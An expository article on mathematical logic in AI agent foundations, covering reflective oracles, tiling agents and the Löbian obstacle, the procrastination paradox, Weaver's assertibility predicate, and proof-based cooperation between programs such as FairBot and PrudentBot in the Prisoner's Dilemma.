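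*Infinitesimally False* defends a theory of truth based on Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth comes in degrees. The philosopher Hartry Field had rejected this theory because Greg Restall proved that a version with "all" and "some" is ω-inconsistent. The post argues that Field was too quick to reject it. The statements about the liar with threshold 1 that have probability 1 in Christiano's distribution are together ω-inconsistent too, so anyone who finds Restall's result fatal should be equally worried about the reflection principle.

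Tarski's theorem also still applies to a probability function that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which probability functions do this, because the framework interprets arithmetic by the standard natural numbers. A formula of arithmetic that defined such a function would make arithmetical truth definable, which Tarski's theorem forbids. Gaifman and Snir knew of this difficulty and required a definition only for the probabilities of elementary empirical sentences, which determine all the others. The limit-computable distribution avoids this difficulty because it has to give probability 1 to the theorems of T, but not to every truth of arithmetic, so a formula can define it without defining truth.

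The most productive extension of this idea came from within MIRI's circle in 2015, when Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which apply it to programs instead of sentences. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may flip coins and consult the same oracle. For programs that always stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. A fixed-point argument like the one above shows that such oracles exist.

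A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would then always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

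Game theory also uses randomness to resolve this kind of circular reasoning. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Either player can exploit a predictable opponent, so the only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. Agents with a reflective oracle reach this outcome when they reason about each other. In general, they play Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. They calculate each action's payoff directly, as Fallenstein had proposed in reply to Drescher.

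*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) applies these oracles to an old problem about players who learn. Each player should start with beliefs that give positive probability to the strategies its opponents actually use. But the opponents' best strategies depend on their beliefs about the player, and so on without end, and several impossibility theorems suggest that no reasonable set of beliefs can meet the requirement. A reflective oracle avoids these results by fixing one consistent solution that all the players know. The resulting beliefs are limit-computable, like Eisenstat's distribution, so a program can approximate them more and more closely but can never determine how close it is.

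## Agents that trust their successors

Besides reflective probability, workshop participants tried another route to self-trust, in which they kept ordinary proof and asked how a machine could prove that its successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, and participants in the later workshops adopted its definitions. Fallenstein granted that a realistic AI would need probabilities to reason about the physical world, but thought it reasonable to start with machines that act only on proofs.

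### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a machine runs a reactor, and its goal G is that the reactor does not melt down. It reasons in a proof system T that is at least as strong as PA. It takes an action b only if T proves b → G, "if I do b, then G".

The machine now considers handing over to a successor that uses the same system and the same rule. It can read the successor's program, so it can prove that the successor will do b only if □(b → G). But its own rule demands more than this. Before it hands over, it has to prove that G will hold whatever the successor does. So for each action b that the successor might take, it needs the step

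□(b → G) → (b → G).

This is the assumption of Löb's theorem, with b → G in place of S. T can therefore prove this step only if it can already prove b → G. For example, the first machine can trust its successor to choose between opening a valve and leaving it shut only if it can prove in advance that both choices are safe, in which case safety doesn't depend on the successor's judgment.

The first machine could instead wait for each of the successor's proofs and check it line by line. That would defeat the purpose of building a better successor, which is to find actions and proofs that the first machine couldn't have found.

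### Three generations

The obstacle disappears if the successor uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves φ of a number, then φ is true of that number", one for each formula φ. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers, so the axioms added at each step mean that the previous theory is sound.

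A machine that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁. The successor will have a proof in T₁ for each of its actions, and the axioms of T₂ let the first machine infer that a statement is true from the fact that T₁ proves it. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the axioms are about proofs in T₁, not proofs in T₂. In the same way, the second machine can approve a third that uses PA. The third can't approve a fourth that has the full strength of PA.

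Each generation can prove less than the one before. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is that certain sequences of numbers always fall back to zero after growing enormously. PA can prove this for each starting number separately. It can also prove that it has a proof for every starting number, but it can't prove the general theorem. T₁ can, because its axioms allow the step from "PA proves it for n" to "it is true for n". So the second machine could rely on the theorem when it chose an action, but the third could not.

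A machine that started with T₁₀₀ would have a hundred generations before it reached PA. Starting at infinity doesn't help either. The ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite, beginning with ω, and a theory T_ω could contain the axioms of T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A machine that used T_ω could choose T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ for its successor, but it would have to choose some finite number, and the countdown would continue from there. The countdown ends whichever ordinal the machine starts with, because any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

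### Parametric polymorphism

The tiling paper offered two ways around this. Fallenstein found one at the April 2013 workshop and named it parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique in which one piece of code works for many types of data. It replaces the number of remaining generations with a symbol, κ, which stands for a natural number whose value the theory does not specify.

In a simple version, the theory T_κ consists of PA plus the axioms

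if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The axioms of T_κ allow anything the theory proves to be taken as true, but each use of this rule lowers κ by one. These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, so everything that T_κ proves is true when κ is 0. When κ is 1, the axioms amount to exactly this statement, so they are true then too. The same step leads from 1 to 2, and so on.

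Each machine now acts only if T_κ proves that its action leads to κ steps without a meltdown. The first machine can then approve handing over to a successor with the same theory and the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is larger, the successor will act only on a proof that κ steps without a meltdown will follow, and the axioms imply that at least κ − 1 such steps really will follow. Adding the present step, which the first machine has checked, makes κ. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

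However, T_κ can't prove that κ is above 0, because it would then prove its own consistency, with 0=1 as φ. The machine therefore has a guarantee for κ steps but no proof that κ is even 1. We can see from outside that the guarantee holds for every number, but the machine can't use that argument. The loss of strength also returns in another form, because T_κ can prove its own consistency only on the assumption that κ is above 0, and each handover uses up one unit of κ. Participants in the December 2013 workshop considered a conjecture that one version of the method would avoid this loss. The conjecture turned out to be false, and Fallenstein wrote up the result.

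The method also doesn't work for some goals, such as "somebody eventually presses the button", which can't be divided between one machine and the next the way "no meltdown in the next κ steps" can.

### The procrastination paradox

The other construction in the tiling paper, due to Herreshoff, is an infinite list of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … in which each theory proves the next one sound. The numbers now go up with each generation, and the list has no weakest theory at which the machines would have to stop.

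The obvious definition is that Uₙ consists of PA plus the statement that Uₙ₊₁ is sound. Each theory is then defined in terms of the next, but definitions of this kind still pick out exactly one sequence. Stiennon wrote up the proof, by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. In this case, however, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, because PA can prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent.

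To see why that makes U₀ inconsistent, let E be the statement "some theory on the list is consistent". Assume E, and let Uₖ be a consistent theory on the list. Uₖ proves that Uₖ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves E. Since Uₖ also contains PA, the theory PA + E must be consistent. So PA + E proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that no theory on the list is consistent. Since U₀ contains PA, it proves that U₁ is inconsistent, but it also proves that U₁ is consistent.

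Herreshoff avoided this by adding a condition. Uₙ now states that Uₙ₊₁ is sound *if n is not the code number of a proof of 0=1 in ZFC*. For any particular n, PA can check the condition by computation, so each Uₙ still proves that Uₙ₊₁ is sound. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent. This blocks the first step of the argument about E, and the theories are consistent as long as ZFC is.

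They are not sound, however, and a story about a button shows why. Machine n uses the theory Uₙ, and its goal is that somebody presses the button at some time, however late. It presses the button itself unless it finds a proof in Uₙ that a later machine will. With unlimited time to search, it finds this one:

1. Machine n+1 either presses the button or does not.
2. If it does not, it has found a proof in Uₙ₊₁ that some machine after it will.
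3. Whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true, so in that case some machine after n+1 does press the button.
4. Either way, some machine after n presses the button.

So machine n does not press the button. The same reasoning applies to every machine in the chain, so none of them ever presses it, and every theory on the list has proved something false.

The assumption in line 3 is false. Lines 1 and 2 only describe how machine n+1 works, and line 4 follows from the others. The false assumption leads to no contradiction, because the theories are only ω-inconsistent, like the beliefs about the liar with threshold 1. U₀ proves that some machine presses the button, but it also proves of each machine 0, 1, 2 and so on that it does not. The theories can all be true only in a world with infinitely large numbers, where a machine with an infinite number presses the button. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*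 credits the general theorem to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, none of them can be true of the ordinary numbers alone. The proof requires that arithmetic can describe the series, as it can for any series a machine could compute.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* blamed the induction instead. Each machine's argument rests on the next machine's, so the chain has no base case. If the universe is finite, or if the first machine builds in a countdown that must end, some machine presses the button. A deadline does solve the problem, because the last machine can't find a proof that a later one will press in time, so it presses. But line 4 follows from line 3, and it is the trust in line 3 that lets the argument work without a base case.

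The same commenter couldn't see why the paradox was a problem to solve, and doubted that agents in real life could endlessly leave a task to their successors. One answer was that any human sees at once that the way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal system that leaves this out has not captured how humans reason. Another was that the problem lies in the goal, which counts pressing the button as full success however late it happens and never pressing it as complete failure. The value therefore jumps at infinity, which it would not do if each delay reduced it a little. In the same set-up, agents that use Christiano's probability function or reflective oracles, rather than acting on proofs, can also put off pressing the button forever.

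### Trusting only some conclusions

In December 2013 Fallenstein and Christiano modified Herreshoff's list by replacing "sound" with "consistent", so that each theory claims less about the next. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* defines the new theory Vₙ as PA plus the statement that if n is not the code number of a ZFC proof of 0=1, then Vₙ₊₁ is consistent.

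The proof that the theories are consistent uses the condition. We work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a proof of 0=1 in ZFC. The condition fails at n, so Vₙ has no more theorems than PA. The theory before it amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent", the one before that adds the consistency of this theory, and after finitely many steps we reach V₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then V₀ is consistent.

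Now suppose V₀ were inconsistent. The proof of the contradiction could be checked in ZFC, so ZFC would prove that V₀ is inconsistent, and hence that ZFC itself is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, V₀ is too. The later theories are then consistent by induction, because if Vₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Vₙ would prove that and contradict its own axiom. Each Vₙ is then also sound, since the only axiom it adds to PA is the true statement that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent.

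A machine that can prove a theory consistent can also trust some of what the theory proves. A Π₁ statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, has the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one that a computer can carry out. If a Π₁ statement is false, some number fails the test, and PA can prove that it fails because a proof in PA can reproduce the computation. A consistent theory that contains PA therefore never proves a false Π₁ statement. Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent, so a machine that reasons in Vₙ can trust every Π₁ statement that Vₙ₊₁ proves.

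So a machine that uses Vₙ can hand over to one that uses Vₙ₊₁ as long as the goal is a Π₁ statement. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable, a computer could in principle check whether the world still exists at time t, and the goal is that it exists at every t. In the button story, "machine k presses the button" means that no number codes a certain proof, so it is already a claim about all numbers. The goal, "some machine presses the button", puts a "there is" in front of that claim, so it isn't a Π₁ statement. The machines can no longer use line 3 for such a goal, so they don't procrastinate.

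Logicians have found a similar limit on such sequences. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number such that for all numbers …", which is the form of the claim about the button. No computably listable sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories has each theory proving the 2-consistency of the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from this known result and investigates sequences that no computer could list, which a machine therefore couldn't use.

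The theories V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on still lose something at each step, since Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent and Vₙ₊₁ can't prove this itself. Fallenstein argued that the loss is slight. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which corresponds roughly to the length of the processes the theory can prove will end. The ordinals of these theories never increase along the list and can't decrease forever, so from some point on they are all the same. Fallenstein guessed that every theory on the list has the same ordinal as PA, but had no time to check.

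One reader objected that a machine might as well use V₀ throughout, since V₀ proves everything the later theories prove. Fallenstein replied that the same argument would rule out every sound theory, since adding the statement that a theory is consistent always gives a stronger theory. A machine that uses V₀ can build a successor that uses V₁ but not one that uses V₀.

To cover goals that are not obviously Π₁, the participants combined this kind of sequence with parametric polymorphism. They called the result Fallenstein's monster because it looked stitched together, and Soares wrote it up. The first version looked even more stitched together, because they invented it before they had the sound version of the sequence. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the paper contains an unpolished form of a technique for goals such as "do X eventually, but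 you may wait a while before you choose a deadline". Ordinals suit such goals because a machine can stay at ω while it has no deadline, and its first step down from ω takes it to a finite number, which sets the deadline.

### Weaver's response

A weaker kind of trust causes trouble even when no second machine will act. MIRI invited Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, to give a tutorial on this, and he attended the first day of the December workshop. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) responded to the tiling paper with a set of puzzles, most of them adapted from it.

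In the first puzzle, a machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the same formal system as the machine. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a statement the machine needs before it may act. By Löb's theorem, the machine can't infer A from "A has a proof", so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can predict the result. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the missing ability naturalistic trust. Telling the machine to accept "A has a proof" as equivalent to A would solve this puzzle, but not the one in which the machine has proved "either A is true or A has a proof" and can prove neither half.

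In another puzzle, as with Goodstein's theorem, the machine can prove that every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof, but it can't prove that A holds for all numbers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for a system in which the general statement always follows. Weaver showed that no such system exists. Let A(g) mean that g is not the code of a proof of 0=1 in the system. The system can prove that every instance has a proof. If g is not such a code, a mechanical check proves A(g). If it is, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). A system of the kind they wanted would therefore prove that A holds for all numbers, and so prove its own consistency.

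Weaver's solution was to add a predicate, "is assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. Whatever is true is assertible, in the constructive sense that a proof of a statement is also a proof that the statement is assertible. The converse, "if A is assertible, then A", is not an axiom. Weaver also gave up the law that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. These changes block the liar paradox. Let L be the statement "L is not assertible". L leads to a contradiction, so it is false. A paradox would require inferring L from "L is assertible", and no rule permits that.

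A system with this predicate can prove that all of its theorems are assertible, because it has an axiom that its main axioms are assertible and its rules of inference preserve assertibility. It can also prove that its consistency is assertible. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because the system can't go on to prove the consistency itself. Weaver then proposed a rule for action: if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This rule solves all of the puzzles above. In the either-or case, for instance, A is assertible whether it is true or has a proof, so the machine may act.

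In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein commented on the first puzzle with a parable about a thesis adviser's theorem. A student uses such a theorem every day without checking the adviser's proof, but Löb's theorem seems to prevent the machine from doing the same.

Weaver was more cautious about successors that act. In that case the first machine must justify every decision the second will make, and he thought any solution to the problem as stated would probably have a "nonstandard flavor", as his own does. Each machine in his chain must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. Each machine's κ is one larger than its successor's. Since the chain is endless, κ would have to decrease by one forever, which is impossible for ordinary natural numbers. The system is consistent only because no contradiction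 can be derived from finitely many of these conditions.

This makes it hard to say what the permission guarantees. Weaver proved that his basic system never proves a false arithmetical statement to be assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on for any finite number of repetitions. That proof doesn't cover κ, which is not an ordinary finite number. He assumed that his theorems carry over to the extended system. The argument by which one machine approves the next would also work if each machine did nothing but switch on another, so a chain of Weaver's machines could procrastinate too.

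### Tiling agents since the workshops

MIRI next put such agents in more specific environments. Fallenstein and Soares had proved that certain agents can approve similar successors if they can prove a few convenient facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adapted this proof and showed that networks of causes and effects with a particular structure meet the requirement.

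Some people proposed requiring the first machine to prove less. A reader of Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested in effect that it need only check that its successor will also require a proof of safety in T before each action, and will build only successors that do the same. The machine never has to prove that T is sound, but if T is sound, every action in the chain is safe. The reader saw the drawback that no machine in the chain could ever change to a better logic. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) returned to a similar idea and found that basic tiling seems to work if an agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of proving safety directly. He noted that somebody else had suggested this thirteen years earlier.

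The larger change has been from proof to probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recalls Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent can think it very likely that its successor's conclusions are true without having a proof. Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent would tile, and the pilot workshop's probability function gives a reason for caution, since it assigns probability 0 to its own reflectiveness. *Understanding Trust* sketches some first positive results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. These agents only need to find that no change to themselves looks better than staying as they are, so they don't have to certify a successor.

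The results depend on strong assumptions. One is that the agent knows exactly which action its future self will judge best, but an agent that could work that out would have little need to defer to its future self. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows the agent to be wrong by a small amount and finds that the error passes into the final result without growing. For the agent to keep its design, the error must also shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the changes it could make to itself. This condition depends on how well the agent can learn to predict its own later choices and doesn't involve Löb's theorem.

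It is also disputed whether anyone needs to overcome the original obstacle. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling agents, accepted that the obstacle matters for a machine that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter preferred to study systems that never rewrite their top level, while the levels below it can still become very powerful. Such a system never has to approve a replacement for the part that approves changes.

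## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem prevents a machine that acts only on proofs from approving a successor with the same proof system. At the April 2013 workshop, participants used the same theorem to show that programs can cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that read each other's code and cooperate in a game where, by the standard analysis, both players should betray each other. The programs don't have to be copies of each other, and no opponent can take advantage of them.

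### Testing for identical code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives your payoff first and the other player's second.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gains you one point and lowers the other player's score by two, whatever the other player does. In a one-round game, each player therefore does better by defecting, and both get one point when they could have had two by cooperating.

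In another version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing directly. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Game theorists have studied this version since the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of DefectBot, which always defects, are a program equilibrium, but there are also cooperative equilibria.

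The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If I submit CliqueBot, you get 2 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. In the ordinary game your choice can't affect mine, but here a change to your program changes what my program does.

Tests for identical code can support many other outcomes. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Filan an example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player always cooperates, the other cooperates 60 percent of the time, and each program defects if the other's code is not what the players agreed on. With the payoffs above, the first player gets 1.2 on average and the second gets 2.4. This is a bad deal for the first player, who still has reason to keep it because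 breaking it would bring only 1.

Because CliqueBot compares text, an extra space or comment in one copy is enough to make two CliqueBots defect against each other. They also defect if one is written as "if the codes match, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if the codes differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, found the same fragility in the programs that Lance Fortnow studied in 2009. The players could agree on a list of acceptable programs, but then people would have to do all the reasoning about who deserves cooperation beforehand. Cruder textual tests are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early online tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code, and he thought that the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

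A program would do better to respond to what its opponent does than to how the opponent's code is written. Running the opponent's code and copying its move is the obvious way to do this, but if both programs do it, they run each other forever and neither produces a move.

### FairBot

FairBot searches for a proof instead. It cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. The definition refers to FairBot's own code, which the diagonal lemma allows. For now, we assume that FairBot can search through all proofs, however long.

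No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will too, and PA proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is not obvious, since each program needs a proof about the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none got it right at first. Most expected both proof searches to fail.

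Suppose that two people have written FairBot independently, so that the codes differ. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA can read off from the codes that

□B → A and □A → B.

Now suppose that "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and B has a proof, so by these two rules A and B are both true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves

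□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself.

The argument leads to cooperation rather than defection because the programs need a proof to cooperate and otherwise defect. If PA could prove that the two programs defect, it would prove that certain proofs don't exist. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do. Oesterheld pointed out that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels here. If a program defects when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, then by the same argument two copies of it defect against each other.

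FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. They do so if both systems can prove everything that some common system, such as PA, can prove, and the common system can show this. Barasz and colleagues give the extreme example of two FairBots that cooperate even though one uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and the other uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent".

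No program can get the payoff of 3 against FairBot. Critch imagined two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment. The second might seem to do better by printing "defect", since what it prints can't affect the first. But a program that printed "defect" would have different code, and the first FairBot would have read that code before it moved. Critch took this as evidence that we can't judge the decisions of transparent programs only by what their outputs cause.

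### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could safely have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues thought that anyone who sees this as a virtue may be treating CooperateBot too much like a person. They asked the reader to imagine having a cold and deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by going out and infecting their friends. It would be different if the virus could predict its host's choice and mutate accordingly.

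PrudentBot distinguishes these cases by checking how its opponent treats DefectBot. It cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

No opponent can exploit PrudentBot, because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot also requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects, and PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot.

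PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. The first step is to show that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would then be inconsistent, which an axiom of PA+1 rules out. PA can verify that this PA+1 proof exists, so PA proves that FairBot meets PrudentBot's condition about DefectBot. PA therefore also proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot's rule is the same with the names exchanged, so both cooperate by the same argument as for two FairBots.

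PrudentBot's game against its own copy works in the same way. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, so PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA then proves that the statement "PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot" is equivalent to its own provability. This is Henkin's sentence, so it is provable and PrudentBot cooperates.

The DefectBot condition needs PA+1 because FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot only when a search for a proof fails. PA can't prove that such a search fails, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against a copy of itself. A system stronger than PA+1 would also work, and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

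Barasz and colleagues proved that a simpler program, which examines only how its opponent treats it, can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it bases its decision on what PA can prove. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot will find this proof and cooperate. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the program has the same information about both opponents and has to treat them alike. The post *Yet more modal combat* proposes a program that uses both a weak and a strong proof system. It defects against CooperateBot because the weak system can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, but to cooperate with FairBot, it needs FairBot to use a strong enough proof system.

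### Modal agents

We can write the rules for both programs as formulas. Let X(Y) mean "X cooperates with Y", and let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0=1. Then ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, and "PA+1 proves φ" becomes □(¬□⊥ → φ). With FB for FairBot, PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the rules are

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

A modal agent is any program with a rule of this kind. The rule can refer to how the opponent acts against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Every such reference must be inside a □, so the agent acts only on what can be proved about its opponent. CooperateBot, whose rule is always true, and DefectBot, whose rule is always false, are also modal agents.

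When two modal agents play, their formulas determine their moves. Two programs with the same formula make the same move against any modal agent, even if their code differs. An opponent that isn't a modal agent can treat them differently, for example by recognising the exact code of one of them. Modal agents also treat two opponents alike if PA proves that the opponents always behave alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its exact copy but not with a rewritten version that does the same thing.

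### Working out the result level by level

Nobody has to search for proofs to find out how two modal agents play. A mechanical procedure from provability logic, the logic of □, gives the answer. It fills in a table of truth values at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, using one special rule:

□φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so every statement that begins with □ is true there, even □⊥. An agent's rule puts every reference to its opponent inside a □, so its move at each level depends only on lower levels, which we have already filled in.

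Here is FairBot against FairBot, with A and B as before.

| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □B: PA proves that the second cooperates | true | true | true | true |
| A: the first cooperates | true | true | true | true |
| □A: PA proves that the first cooperates | true | true | true | true |
| B: the second cooperates | true | true | true | true |

At level 0, □A and □B are automatically true, so both programs cooperate. At level 1, □A and □B are true because A and B were true at level 0, so both programs cooperate again. The same reasoning applies at every higher level.

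PrudentBot against CooperateBot (CB) is more interesting.

| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □CB(PB): PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
| ¬□⊥: PA is consistent | false | true | true | true |
| ¬CB(DB): CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | false | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB) | true | false | false | false |
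| □(¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB)): PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | true | false | false |
| PB(CB): PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false |

The fourth row is true at level 0 because an "if" statement with a false condition is true. It is false from level 1 on. The fifth row is still true at level 1, where it depends only on level 0, but becomes false at level 2, where it also depends on level 1. PrudentBot therefore defects from level 2 on.

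Every such table eventually stops changing. A statement □φ can change only once as we go up the levels, from true to false, because after φ has failed at one level, □φ is false at all higher levels. The rules of two agents contain only finitely many such statements, so from some level on nothing changes.

The value the table settles on is the real outcome. At level 0, PA is inconsistent. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. All of these systems are in fact consistent, so we can disregard any particular level. More precisely, if a statement in the table is true at level n and every level above it, then PA+n proves it, and PA+n proves only true statements. In the example, PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PA+1 can't prove this, because PrudentBot still cooperates at level 1.

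The levels also show why PrudentBot can't use PA for both conditions. A version that did would cooperate with everyone at level 0, including DefectBot, so the statement "PA proves that this program defects against DefectBot" would be false at level 1. The program would then defect against its own copy at level 1 and above. Two of the paper's authors wrote software that evaluates games between modal agents and used it to check the results.

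### Limited proof searches

Real computers can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to hold for programs that only search proofs up to a fixed length, because logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch worked out the details for FairBot.

FairBotₖ is a FairBot that examines only proofs of up to k symbols. The proof of Löb's theorem may not work under this limit, because it repeatedly goes from a proof to a second proof that the first one exists. The second proof can be longer than the first and might exceed the limit.

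Critch's theorem is about a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n symbols", and let f(k) be the limit on length that goes with k. Suppose that the proof system proves, for all k at once,

□ₙp(k) → p(k), where n = f(k).

Then, if f(k) grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Critch estimated that in a well-designed proof system f(k) has to grow only slightly faster than the number of digits in k.

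The proof works because one general argument covers all values of k. That argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as k has digits. If k is a million, writing it takes seven digits, while FairBotₖ can examine proofs of up to a million symbols. The general argument may be very long, but for large enough k the whole proof fits within FairBotₖ's limit.

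For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy, and the limit f(k) is k. If there is a proof of p(k) within the limit, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's assumption holds. Two copies therefore cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch extended this to pairs of different programs with different limits. Two such programs cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and if each one's limit allows for the length of the other's code.

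This answers the objection that FairBot is impossible to run, but doesn't make FairBot practical. Critch proved that a threshold exists without calculating it, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Barasz and colleagues had listed "intractably long computations" among the artificial features of their set-up.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited searches. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof fails against DefectBot. With unlimited searches, it can prove this by moving from PA to PA+1, but with limited searches the only counterpart of a stronger system is a higher limit. One can always show that a search up to k symbols fails by going through every possible proof, but writing this out takes far more than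 k symbols. Whether a proof of about k symbols exists depends on how briefly a system can prove that it has no short contradictions, which is an open problem.

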